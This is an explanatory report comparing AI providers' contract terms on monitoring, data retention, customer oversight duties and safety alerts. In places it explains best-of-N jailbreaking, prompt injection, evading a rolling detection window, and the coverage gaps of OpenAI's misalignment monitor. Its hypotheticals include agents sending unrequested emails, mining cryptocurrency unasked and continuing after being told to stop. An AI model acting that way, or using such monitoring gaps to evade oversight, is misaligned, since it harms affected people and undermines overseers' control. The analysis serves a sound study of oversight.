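# What commercial AI contracts require on monitoring, safety feedback and incident disclosure

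## The documents that make up an AI contract and how to read them

A commercial AI contract is the set of terms under which a business uses an AI model that another company runs. The business sends text, images or files to the model over the internet and gets text, code or pictures back. It pays by volume of use or by the number of staff with accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish standard contracts on their websites. A buyer accepts the contract by clicking a button or by starting to use the service.

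Much of an AI contract reads like a contract for cloud software, but the product behaves differently. A model can do harmful things that neither its maker nor its user asked for, and some models now work as agents that send messages, make purchases and operate other software on someone's behalf. When an agent goes wrong, the contract does much to determine who has to notice, who has to tell the people affected and who bears the loss, often through clauses that the drafters wrote with other problems in mind.

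### The parties

The simplest contract is between a provider, which offers the model as a service, and a customer, the business that contracts for the model and uses it. Some laws call the customer the deployer. Many real arrangements involve more parties. For example, an insurer might buy claims-handling software from a small vendor that built it on Claude and reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts. Anthropic is the provider, AWS is a cloud reseller, the vendor is the customer, and the insurer's claims staff are end users. If the software wrongly rejects a claim from the other motorist in an accident, that motorist is an outsider, who has signed nothing with any of these parties.

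Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers who buy through a reseller to follow the reseller's policies as well as Anthropic's, and disclaim responsibility for the reseller's platform. On Bedrock and Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, Anthropic ordinarily has no access to customers' prompts or the model's answers, so it may be unable to see the model's failures even though it knows the model best.

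An AI company's terms can also bind businesses that buy software from another vendor. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements whose buyers accept the most current version of Anthropic's commercial terms along with the software. An insurer that buys software this way takes on obligations set by a company it never dealt with. OpenAI also holds its customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, including what people do through an application that the customer built.

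These documents give outsiders no rights. In section 16.10 of the Services Agreement, OpenAI and its customer agree that nothing in the agreement gives a third party a claim. An outsider, such as a motorist, can still sue under general law, for example for negligence, but cannot enforce a promise in the contract. The documents deal with outsiders mainly by setting out which party may have to pay their claims.

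### The layers, and which one wins

OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists 38 documents, including a British tax strategy and rules for advertisers. A business that builds on a model needs about six of them, including the order form, which is different for each purchase.

| Document | What it holds | Rank in a conflict (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | Price, quantities, dates and whatever else the two sides write in | 1 |
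| Service-specific terms | Rules for single products and features | 2 |
| Main agreement | Payment, confidentiality, suspension, warranty, indemnity, liability cap | 3 |
| Usage policies | Forbidden uses | 4 |
| Data processing addendum | Handling of personal data, notice of data breaches | None given |
| Technical documentation | How the service works and how to connect to it | None given |

Section 16.2 of OpenAI's agreement sets the ranking, which can reverse the effect of the main agreement read alone. In the main agreement, OpenAI promises to defend the customer against claims that the services infringe intellectual property, but excludes claims that arise from "Customer Content", which it defines to include the model's output. On its own, that exclusion would leave the customer unprotected when the model reproduces somebody's article. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which rank one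 level higher, extend the promise to output, with six exceptions. They also withdraw it entirely for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that makes synthetic voices from written descriptions.

A low-ranked document can still bind customers. Any higher-ranked document overrides the usage policies where the two conflict, but a prohibition on writing malware, for example, rarely conflicts with anything. Under the main agreement, customers must not break the policies, and OpenAI may suspend the service if they do.

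The ranking is unclear in two places. OpenAI's definition of "Policies", the lowest layer, includes the service-specific terms, so these appear in the list twice, at the second rank and the fourth. The higher rank is surely the intended one, since the service terms themselves prevail over the customer's "Agreement". But for the purposes of the service terms, OpenAI defines "Agreement" to cover any agreement governing use of the services, which arguably includes a signed order form. If it does, the order form and the service terms each have a clause giving them priority over the other. A customer that negotiates something into an order form would be wise to add a statement there that it overrides the service terms, mentioning them by name.

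The data processing addendum governs personal data. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) prevailed over the main agreement wherever the two conflicted, but the current version, which OpenAI (2025) brought into force on 1 January 2026, has no such clause, and section 16.2 omits the addendum from its list. This could matter for monitoring, because the main agreement lets OpenAI use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, while the addendum limits it to processing personal data only to deliver the services "pursuant to the Agreement and this DPA". Scanning prompts for abuse is permitted if the quoted words bring in the main agreement's purposes, but not on a stricter reading, and no rule of precedence settles which reading applies. The first seems more likely, though a customer could have argued for the second with more confidence under the 2024 wording.

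Technical documentation looks like a manual but also works partly as a contract. OpenAI promises that its services will conform to the documentation "in all material respects", which is the only promise about performance in the main agreement. Customers who connect their own software to the models must use the models as the documentation prescribes. OpenAI writes the documentation, so it sets the standard for both its own services and how these customers use the models.

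Anthropic's contract has a similar structure. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate a usage policy, a list of supported countries, the service-specific terms and a data processing addendum. The service-specific terms take precedence for the service they cover, but there is no ranked list of documents like OpenAI's.

### Four terms of art

A warranty is a promise about what the seller is providing, and the buyer can claim for breach if the promise is false. OpenAI warrants that its services conform to their documentation and otherwise provides them "as is". Anthropic warrants little beyond its authority to sign the contract. An indemnity is a promise to defend the other party against certain third-party claims and pay the resulting costs. A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other under the contract. Both companies set it at the previous twelve months' fees, with exceptions.

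Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Customers with confidential material value this, but it removes the record needed to reconstruct a failure. Anthropic has made zero data retention unavailable by default for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, the company keeps these models' traffic for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Eligible customers can get a temporary exception.

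### Misbehaviour, misuse, breach and infringement

Four kinds of event can look alike to the person they harm and lead to quite different duties under the contract.

Misbehaviour is a model or agent doing something harmful or unauthorised that its user did not ask for. For example, a claims clerk asks the insurer's software to summarise a file, and the software also emails the motorist a rejection. Misuse is a person using the model for a purpose that the terms or the law forbid, such as forging letters from a bank. A security breach is unauthorised access to an account, system or data, as when a thief logs in with the clerk's stolen password and copies medical records. Infringement is a violation of someone's intellectual property. This could happen if the software produces a customer leaflet containing pages from a published guide.

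OpenAI handles misuse through its policies and its power to suspend, breaches through duties to notify, and infringement through an indemnity. Neither its May 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms have a defined term for misbehaviour. The unrequested email therefore falls under general clauses about the customer's responsibilities. In OpenAI's agreement, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The closest provision on misbehaviour is in the OpenAI service terms, in the section on dots (the company's name for its agents) and related features. Users are responsible for the actions these agents take on their behalf and for oversight suited to the task.

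Whether anyone has to be told about an incident can depend on how it is labelled. Suppose the vendor had used an OpenAI model and the unrequested email had sent the motorist's medical details to the wrong address. OpenAI must notify its customer of a personal data breach, which it defines as "a breach of security leading to" loss or disclosure of personal data that OpenAI or someone acting for it handles. The definition includes accidental disclosures like this one, but the software used a mailbox that it had permission to use, no intruder got past any defence, and the mailbox belonged to the insurer. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this was a personal data breach, though the wording fits the case of the thief with the stolen password far better.

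For that reason it helps to put the same three questions to every clause, whatever its heading:

- Who can see the problem?
- Who must report it, and to whom?
- Who pays?

The section on dots requires the user to supervise the agent, review its actions and monitor the accounts it can spend from, so the user is expected to notice problems. The user is also responsible for the agent's transactions. The section's only reporting duty is to raise payment errors promptly with the bank or payment provider. A user who catches an agent making unwanted purchases must therefore tell the bank, but has no duty under this section to tell OpenAI, the only company that can fix the agent.

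### The contracts compared

This report compares the published business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS. It contrasts them with an open-weight licence, which lets others download a model and run it on their own machines, where the developer ordinarily does not see what the model does.

The OpenAI clause numbers given above come from an earlier version of the Services Agreement, which took effect on 31 May 2025 according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, lists the current version as updated on 1 December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026. The wording of the two versions appears to be close. Six clauses that ConductAtlas quotes from a copy captured on 19 August 2026 match the older text, and the order of precedence is the same in a version for federal agencies that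 the US General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026. OpenAI last updated its service terms on 13 November 2026. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's commercial terms to 17 June 2025. The clause on Covered Models is in Anthropic's Service Specific Terms, and its list of those models runs to 9 November 2026.

The date printed on a contract doesn't reliably show whether the text has changed. On 13 June 2026, ConductAtlas logged changes to five of the 215 sentences in OpenAI's agreement, but the August copy still had the January date. These changes may have been trivial, like the two logged in May, one of which only removed a phrase from the header. Anthropic commits to emailing customers when it updates any of five named documents. The Covered Models page is not one of them, although adding a model to that page ends zero data retention for that model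 by default.

Older terms can also stay in force. Under the May 2025 agreement, most later updates do not apply to an order form that OpenAI and the customer had already signed. A company that signed a long order in June 2025 may still be bound by the terms in force that month, while one that recently accepted the terms online has the new version.

Published terms are only a starting point for large buyers. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, made a three-year agreement with OpenAI in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the two companies did not disclose the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ServiceNow obtained a higher cap or a right to hear about model failures, and the same is true of other confidential agreements.

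The federal version of OpenAI's terms offers a rare look at a standard form changed for a powerful buyer. OpenAI removed the clause requiring the customer to indemnify it. It can no longer suspend service merely because the customer broke a policy, but it can still do so to meet legal requirements or in a security emergency. Contract disputes follow the procedure set by federal law instead of going to arbitration, and the liability cap no longer applies to injury or death caused by the seller's negligence. Procurement law explains some of these changes, so a private company could not count on getting them. The clause making the customer solely responsible for its use of the model's outputs did not change.

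## Who must watch the system

Commercial AI contracts mostly give the provider the right to monitor but require the customer to do so. If a provider "may" review something, it can choose not to, and the customer has no claim under the contract. A customer that "must" review something, or is "responsible" for reviewing it, can be in breach or have to bear the loss if it doesn't.

OpenAI is unusually explicit that it has no duty to review apps, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, for example to book a restaurant table. Under its rules, OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review, refuse or remove them. In American law, a company that takes on a safety check for other people's benefit can be liable for doing it carelessly, and an express disclaimer like the one in brackets makes that claim harder to bring.

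### How providers monitor

Nearly all monitoring by providers is meant to check whether customers follow usage policies. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy also prohibits customers from allowing their end users to break the rules, so an insurer is responsible to Google for what its claims clerks type.

Google Cloud added section 4.3, on safety and abuse in generative AI, to its terms of service on 17 October 2024. The procedure under that section appears in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a page of technical documentation:

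1. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, scan for signs of abuse.
2. If they detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts and store them for up to 90 days.
3. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and may ask the customer to explain them.
4. If the customer does not deal with the problem, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Google may suspend or end its access.

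The storage period has tripled. In the September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, it was 30 days.

Google logs prompts in this way only for customers on its standard online terms. Companies with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that larger businesses tend to have, are exempt by default. Google therefore monitors a start-up on the standard terms more closely than a bank with a master agreement, even though the bank's agents may handle far more money.

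Google applies stricter rules to models it designates as "Advanced AI". These include Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol models, when customers use them through Google. Google stores every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the company that made the model run automated checks on them. Customers accept these rules for each project in Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which Google last changed on 30 July 2026.

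A customer who accepts the addendum instructs Google to store and review the customer's data. Data protection law generally allows a company that handles personal data for a client to act only on the client's instructions, so Google needs the customer to order the monitoring. If a reseller supplies these models to buyers who are not on Google's standard terms, its contract with them must also let Google enforce equivalent rules directly. This gives Google rights under contracts it has not signed, whereas OpenAI's agreement denies such rights to outsiders.

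Google has a third set of rules for its own "Frontier Models", which include only the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. Its employees may read flagged prompts from customers on the online terms, but not from customers with a Master Agreement.

Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud in much the same way. Microsoft said in 2025 that classifiers check both prompts and answers and rate the severity of any harmful content. If the system flags a possible violation, Microsoft may capture a sample of prompts and answers for review, according to a post on its community site. Microsoft then notifies the customer, who should be ready to respond or risk an interruption of service. Some customers can apply for monitoring without human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may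 then be less accurate.

The storage period on Azure is harder to establish. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, said it was up to 30 days when answering a customer who could no longer find the figure in the documentation. A forum answer is weak support for a term that a customer may need to rely on.

According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, Bedrock's detection of violations was fully automated. No employee read prompts or answers, and Bedrock did not store them by default. If the system found a likely violation, Amazon could ask the customer about its use of the service and suspend a customer that would not comply.

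OpenAI monitors more broadly. By default, it keeps logs of nearly all use of its API, the interface that connects customers' software to its models, for up to 30 days. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or, unusually for a monitoring rule, a third party from harm.

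Eligible customers can have their content left out of these logs, for instance under zero data retention, but OpenAI then makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for meeting any legal requirements on moderation and reporting. They cannot opt out of OpenAI's scans of uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps suspect images for manual review.

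### What the monitoring can miss

All these systems are built to find misuse. Microsoft looks for harmful content and patterns that suggest a breach of its code of conduct. On the Gemini API, which gives developers access to Google's models, automated systems scan for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

Misbehaviour often involves no harmful text. The insurer's unrequested email to the motorist may be polite and lawful, so a classifier that sorts text by type of harm is unlikely to flag it. Microsoft's system also looks for recurring content or behaviour, so it could easily miss a single bad act.

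A provider could instead build a monitor that compares what the user asked for with what the model did, but some contract terms would hinder it. Google's logging for its ordinary models covers prompts, whereas misbehaviour shows up in answers and actions. Reviewers might still see some of it, because software often sends a model's earlier answers back with the next prompt. However, Google may log prompts "solely" to examine whether someone has broken its policies. This limit protects customers' confidential material, but as worded it also prevents Google from searching the logs for faults in its model.

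Google's stated purpose is broader for Advanced AI: "ensuring safe and compliant use", which a lawyer could arguably read as covering misbehaviour. However, Google may store and review only prompts and "Generated Output", and section 20(n) of Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* excludes an agent's actions from Generated Output. Read literally, the addendum lets Google review the text in which a model decided to send an email, but not the record of the email being sent, unless that record appears in a later prompt.

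Providers can also misclassify an AI agent's misbehaviour as a customer's violation. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, Google's terms of October 2026 extend its use restrictions to AI agents. One of the restrictions bars cryptocurrency mining without approval. If an insurer's agent started mining on its own initiative, Google's systems might well detect it, but Google would treat it as a violation by the insurer, which could lose access if it did not fix the problem within 24 hours. The agent would probably stop, but Google would have no contractual reason to find out why it had started.

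Prompt injection raises a similar difficulty. It means slipping instructions into text that a model reads so that the model follows them. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* treats it as a sign that a user is trying to get round safety protections. But when an agent browses the web, the instructions may be hidden in a stranger's page, and the customer may be the victim.

OpenAI's service terms, Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's terms for generative AI do not require the provider to look for misbehaviour by its own model. The closest provision is clause D.1 of Anthropic's terms, in which each side agrees to obey the laws that apply to it. If a law required Anthropic to monitor its models, failing to do so could also breach the contract. Providers do study how their models behave, but these terms give customers no right to demand it.

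### What customers must do

OpenAI's main agreement makes customers responsible for evaluating whether output is accurate and suitable for their purpose, with human review where appropriate. It adds warnings for some products. For example, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its output and must not rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient.

Anthropic's clause D.3 is similar but specifies that the customer must evaluate outputs before using or sharing them. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Clause D.2 requires the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service. The commercial terms have no matching clause that lets the customer ask Anthropic how the model has been behaving.

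These duties suit a model that drafts text for a person to read, but they fit agents badly because an agent acts on its own output. If Claude writes an email and the vendor's software sends it a second later, nobody has evaluated that output before using it. The customer may have tested the system beforehand, and that may be enough, but Anthropic's clause is unclear on this point. Having a clerk approve every email would clearly meet the requirement, but it would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

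OpenAI wrote section 14 of its service terms, on dots, specifically for agents. It requires oversight that suits the task's "potential consequences", including setting clear instructions and limits. An agent that orders printer paper should therefore need less supervision than one that rejects insurance claims. OpenAI reasons that the user decides the agent's access, authority and instructions.

The tools for this supervision vary with the product. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read their staff's content and see logs of how staff use the service. OpenAI mentions no such access for ChatGPT Business, although section 14 does not distinguish between the two products.

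Google goes further than OpenAI. It introduced its agent terms on 8 April 2025 and added a definition of "Agentic AI Services" in early 2026. The customer is "solely responsible" for four things:

- the actions and tasks that the agent performs
- deciding whether an agent is fit for the use
- authorising the agent's access to data, applications and systems
- supervising it in production (live use, as opposed to testing) to avoid any harm it may cause

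The customer's duty to supervise covers agentic features that Google supplies as well as agents that the customer builds. Google defines AI agents to include systems that work "in a supervised or autonomous manner", so the customer must supervise even an agent designed to run without supervision.

OpenAI makes users "responsible" for what dots do, not "solely" responsible as in Google's terms. This leaves some room to argue that OpenAI shares the responsibility when the fault lies in the agent. A Google customer would have to base that argument on something else, for instance general law. OpenAI does use "solely" for actions that users take through apps, and a dot that books a table through an app could fall under both rules.

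Google also makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses Google's safety filters, including any change Google makes to a filter on the customer's instructions and any decision to leave a filter off. For example, a customer that loosens a filter because it blocks legitimate medical questions is responsible for whatever else the filter then lets through.

Microsoft and Amazon have also made customers responsible for oversight, with less focus on agents as a category. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services required customers to build human oversight into their applications. Amazon's responsible AI policy at that time required customers who used AI for consequential decisions, such as those about credit, housing or medical care, to assess the risks, test the system and provide human oversight. Amazon's duty depended on the stakes for the person affected, so it covered a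 system that turns down loan applicants whether or not that system was considered an agent.

### Whether the customer is the right one to watch

Providers justify these terms by arguing that the customer knows best how the system is used, and the argument is a good one when applied to single actions. The customer chose the task, wrote the instructions and granted the access. It knows whether the motorist was supposed to get an email, and it has the sent message in its own mailbox. A prompt may show what the clerk asked for, but not necessarily that the insurer had decided last year to send all rejections automatically. To judge every action, a provider would have to learn each customer's business and read more confidential material than most customers would accept.

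The case is much weaker for rare faults. Suppose a model sends an unrequested email once in every 20,000 claims. An insurer that handles 2,000 claims a month will meet this fault about once in ten months, and may well blame a clerk. If 500 insurers of that size use the same model, there will be about 50 such emails a month, but no single insurer can see the pattern. The provider or the cloud company that hosts the model might see it if either were looking.

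Providers already accept this reasoning for misuse. Anthropic keeps the traffic of its most capable models for this reason, and Google's addendum lets Google aggregate data when it looks for violations. The same reasoning applies to misbehaviour, and the provider, unlike the customer, can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Even an insurer that spots the fault can do little except restrict the agent or stop using it.

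Cloud hosting makes the problem worse because Anthropic usually can't see the traffic. But customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud must agree to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic, which can then look across accounts. The stated purpose is again abuse monitoring.

It is therefore reasonable to make the customer the first to check what its own agent does. But that doesn't justify freeing the provider from all duty to look for faults across its customers, since the customers cannot do this themselves. The table lists providers' current rights in the second column and customers' current duties in the fourth. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon reflect their 2025 documents.

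| Provider | What the provider may watch for | Normal storage for monitoring | What the customer must watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breaches of its policies and agreements; harmful uses | Up to 30 days | Accuracy and suitability of output; agents' actions, messages and purchases |
| Anthropic | Breaches of its usage policy | At least 30 days for its most capable models | Suitability of outputs before use; all activity under its account |
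| Google Cloud | Breaches of its use policies; for Advanced AI, also breaches of other contract terms and unsafe use | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts; up to 30 days for all Advanced AI traffic | Agents' actions, access and fitness for the job; its own use of safety filters; end users' compliance |
| Microsoft | Harmful content; patterns that suggest a breach of its code of conduct | Up to 30 days, according to an employee | Its own applications, through human oversight |
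| Amazon | Breaches of its own policies or the model maker's | None by default | Consequential decisions, through risk assessment, testing and human oversight |

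## Who keeps the records needed to find a problem

A provider can check a single prompt as it arrives and then delete it, but someone has to keep prompts to find a pattern across many of them. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might well ask either question, but the two together look more like preparation for a break-in.

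Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping that one version gets past the model's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with stolen credentials look ordinary one at a time, so a monitor has to compare them with the account's traffic over a longer period.

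Records also help people find and explain misbehaviour. When OpenAI had AI systems review millions of conversations for faults in its models, some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to users, and customers can't report faults they haven't noticed. An investigator also needs the prompt, the model's answer and the log of what happened next to work out whether the clerk, the vendor's code or the model caused the unrequested email to the motorist.

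The provider, the cloud company and the customer could each hold these records. Zero data retention restricts only the provider's copy. The vendor of the claims software can still log everything it sends and receives, and if it doesn't, there may be no record.

### Zero data retention in practice

Customers need OpenAI's prior approval for zero data retention, and some API endpoints (separate addresses for different functions) are not eligible. According to OpenAI's documentation, these include the endpoints for stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and agents. On these endpoints, OpenAI keeps customers' content out of its monitoring logs but may still store "application state", the data a feature saves in order to work. For agents, OpenAI lists this data as stored until deleted.

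Even eligible functions can store some data briefly. OpenAI keeps the results of background jobs for roughly ten minutes and audio outputs for an hour, and its graphics processors can hold encrypted working data for up to 24 hours. If a model sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies. A business that has promised its clients that nobody stores their data therefore needs to check each feature it uses.

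### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic designated two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Covered Models, its label for models that are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and more dangerous if misused. Under section F.1 of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms, the company "may retain and perform safety reviews on Inputs, Outputs, and other data" about customers' use of these models. This "supersedes any modified retention commitments", such as zero data retention.

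A bank that had negotiated zero retention could keep it for older Claude models but not for the new ones. Customers had to switch retention on before they could use the new models, so the bank's lawyers would have gained little in practice by arguing that a signed promise outranks a later change to standard terms.

Customers could limit the effect by separating their work. Anthropic lets them set retention for each workspace, a division of their account, so turning it on in one leaves the others at zero retention. On Microsoft's cloud, customers with zero retention need a separate subscription for the Covered Models.

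The rule also applies to customers who buy Claude through other companies' clouds. Under clause D.2 of the same terms, Anthropic has no access to prompts and outputs on Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI, but the clause now begins "Subject to Section F.2 below". Under F.2, Anthropic processes Covered Model data from those clouds on the customer's behalf, and the customer must confirm this to the cloud company.

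Bedrock had kept data from every earlier model inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For the two new models, AWS accepted only one retention setting, "provider_data_share", and blocked requests from accounts that had not chosen it. AWS told customers that by choosing it they were "explicitly acknowledging instructing us to retain and share data with model providers". AWS's launch post said that Anthropic required human review as well as storage. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that the broker had become a "passthrough".

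By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

Many regulated businesses still could not accept the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use inside the company. The article attributes this partly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR allows a company to store personal data for a lawful purpose for as long as that purpose requires, so the article's claim that the required storage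 violates the law is too sweeping. Contracts and professional secrecy were probably the harder obstacles for many firms.

Anthropic withdrew both models for all users on 12 June, after a US export directive barred foreign nationals from using them. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the 30-day rule unchanged, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026).

Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

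### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns without giving its staff access to the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the following process:

1. Prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and only the customer controls the keys.
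2. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together.
3. If they identify a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity, without the prompts or answers.
4. OpenAI uses this limited signal to decide whether to take action against the account.
5. The customer investigates with its own records. It can choose to send OpenAI relevant material, for example to appeal.

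OpenAI's software still has to process the content, so this protects customers from OpenAI's staff more than from its systems. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the Chinese trade-press article *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026), said that Anthropic at that point wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI left the case with the customer and kept the alert. Gogia warned customers that zero retention makes them responsible for reconstructing incidents, and that OpenAI's system does not replace their own forensic records.

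OpenAI has also reserved the right to make models ineligible for zero retention. Its developer documentation, as it stood on 23 November, sets out four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores for monitoring | Human review at OpenAI | How it comes to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | No prompts or answers | None | OpenAI approves the customer |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or answers; the customer stores them | None | OpenAI approves the customer, which sets up its own storage |
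| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers, in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI gives a specific customer written notice |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes | OpenAI gives a specific customer written notice, if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity" |

OpenAI's exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse applies under all four. For Private Retention, OpenAI has committed to giving notice before it makes a model ineligible, but not to any particular grounds for doing so.

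OpenAI's promise of zero retention is therefore less firm than the August announcement suggests. Anthropic publishes a list of models and applies the same default to everyone who uses them, whereas OpenAI can single out a customer privately. OpenAI's approach spares most customers from retention, but it is harder to plan for because a business can't check in advance whether it will be an exception.

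### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep activity data in their own cloud account, such as in Amazon S3, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Wells Fargo's security chief said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

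Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A customer that wants to exclude Anthropic's reviewers should therefore check that it has switched on fully automated review as well as the other two options. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

Help Net Security noted that Anthropic's published design does not give the length of the rolling window, which matters because an attacker could spread requests out to avoid detection. Anthropic also does not explain what information, if any, it receives when a flag goes to a customer. OpenAI at least receives a category and severity for each alert. If 500 insurers had the same rare fault and the system flagged it, OpenAI could count the alerts even without reading them. It is unclear whether Anthropic could do the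 same.

The Stack reported that after the September change, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can now do so in their own cloud. Customers without the new safeguards or a temporary exemption remain under the 30-day rule. CX Today's headline, which described the change as dropping the retention requirement, was less accurate.

A less prominent change on Bedrock affected more customers. Fable 5.1 requires a setting called "aws_review", under which AWS stores prompts and outputs for human safety review but does not have to share them with Anthropic. The source is AWS's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, as reposted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college. AWS now applies the same requirement to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, but the setting that customers had to choose in June still works and still authorises sharing with Anthropic. Customers that no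 longer want to share would have to change it.

It is less clear who holds the records on Google Cloud. Anthropic says retained data stays there too, but this seems to conflict with Google's requirement that customers agree to share Fable 5 prompts and responses with Anthropic.

### Whether an alert creates a duty to report back

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published description requires the customer to report the outcome of an alert. Under Anthropic's system, the customer's people "take it from there", while OpenAI's customers "can choose to share relevant information".

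Other terms could fill part of the gap. Anthropic can already ask customers about their compliance with its usage policy, but it may not know to ask if it never learns of a flag. Section G of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms also allows extra conditions for optional programmes, which customers see when they apply. If the new safeguards count as such a programme, those conditions could include a duty to report.

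OpenAI has more leverage because it can act on the limited signal. A customer that risks losing access has a good reason to explain what happened. Customers have much less reason to do so when the alert concerns a fault in the model and OpenAI is not threatening suspension.

### Whether the systems look for misbehaviour

Anthropic gave "autonomous misbehavior" as one reason for its new safeguards, but the signals it lists are work towards cyberattacks or biological weapons, and evidence that someone has stolen or leaked an account's credentials. The list is not exhaustive, so the system may look for other signals. The insurer would be unwise to assume that the system would flag an unrequested email.

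OpenAI's announcement comes closer to covering misbehaviour by the AI itself, since one of its examples of a risk is an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. But OpenAI describes its automated systems as able to identify "potential misuse", and it is unclear from the announcement whether the agent in the example would trigger an alert.

Providers' monitoring generally focuses on misuse, but OpenAI also runs a separate system that looks for misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions to check whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. It concentrates on consequential acts, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the monitor covers OpenAI's Astra models in ChatGPT, in its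 coding agent Codex and in parts of the API.

Coverage in the API depends on how the software connects to it. The monitor can stop a conversation if the software uses certain methods of carrying context from one request to the next. Without them, OpenAI can still send alerts but does not stop the agent automatically. The older Chat Completions interface has no coverage. A vendor could therefore lose this protection through a technical choice that its customer, the insurer, never hears about.

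The monitor may also stop a conversation only after the agent has acted, for example by sending an email, and stopping does not undo earlier actions. OpenAI tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

If the email contained the motorist's medical details, the resulting alert might be categorized as "potentially_unintended_data_transfer". OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists this category along with others for data access, destructive activity and anything else. The alert also includes the time, the model, and IDs for the request and response. The vendor has to match those IDs to its own logs to find out what the agent did.

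For customers with zero retention, the alert's "reason" field is empty. API customers lose little information as a result, because the field only describes the category in words. ChatGPT users normally get a fuller explanation and may be able to resume the conversation if the agent's actions were safe. For requests with zero retention, OpenAI cannot explain in detail what it detected, and the conversation cannot resume.

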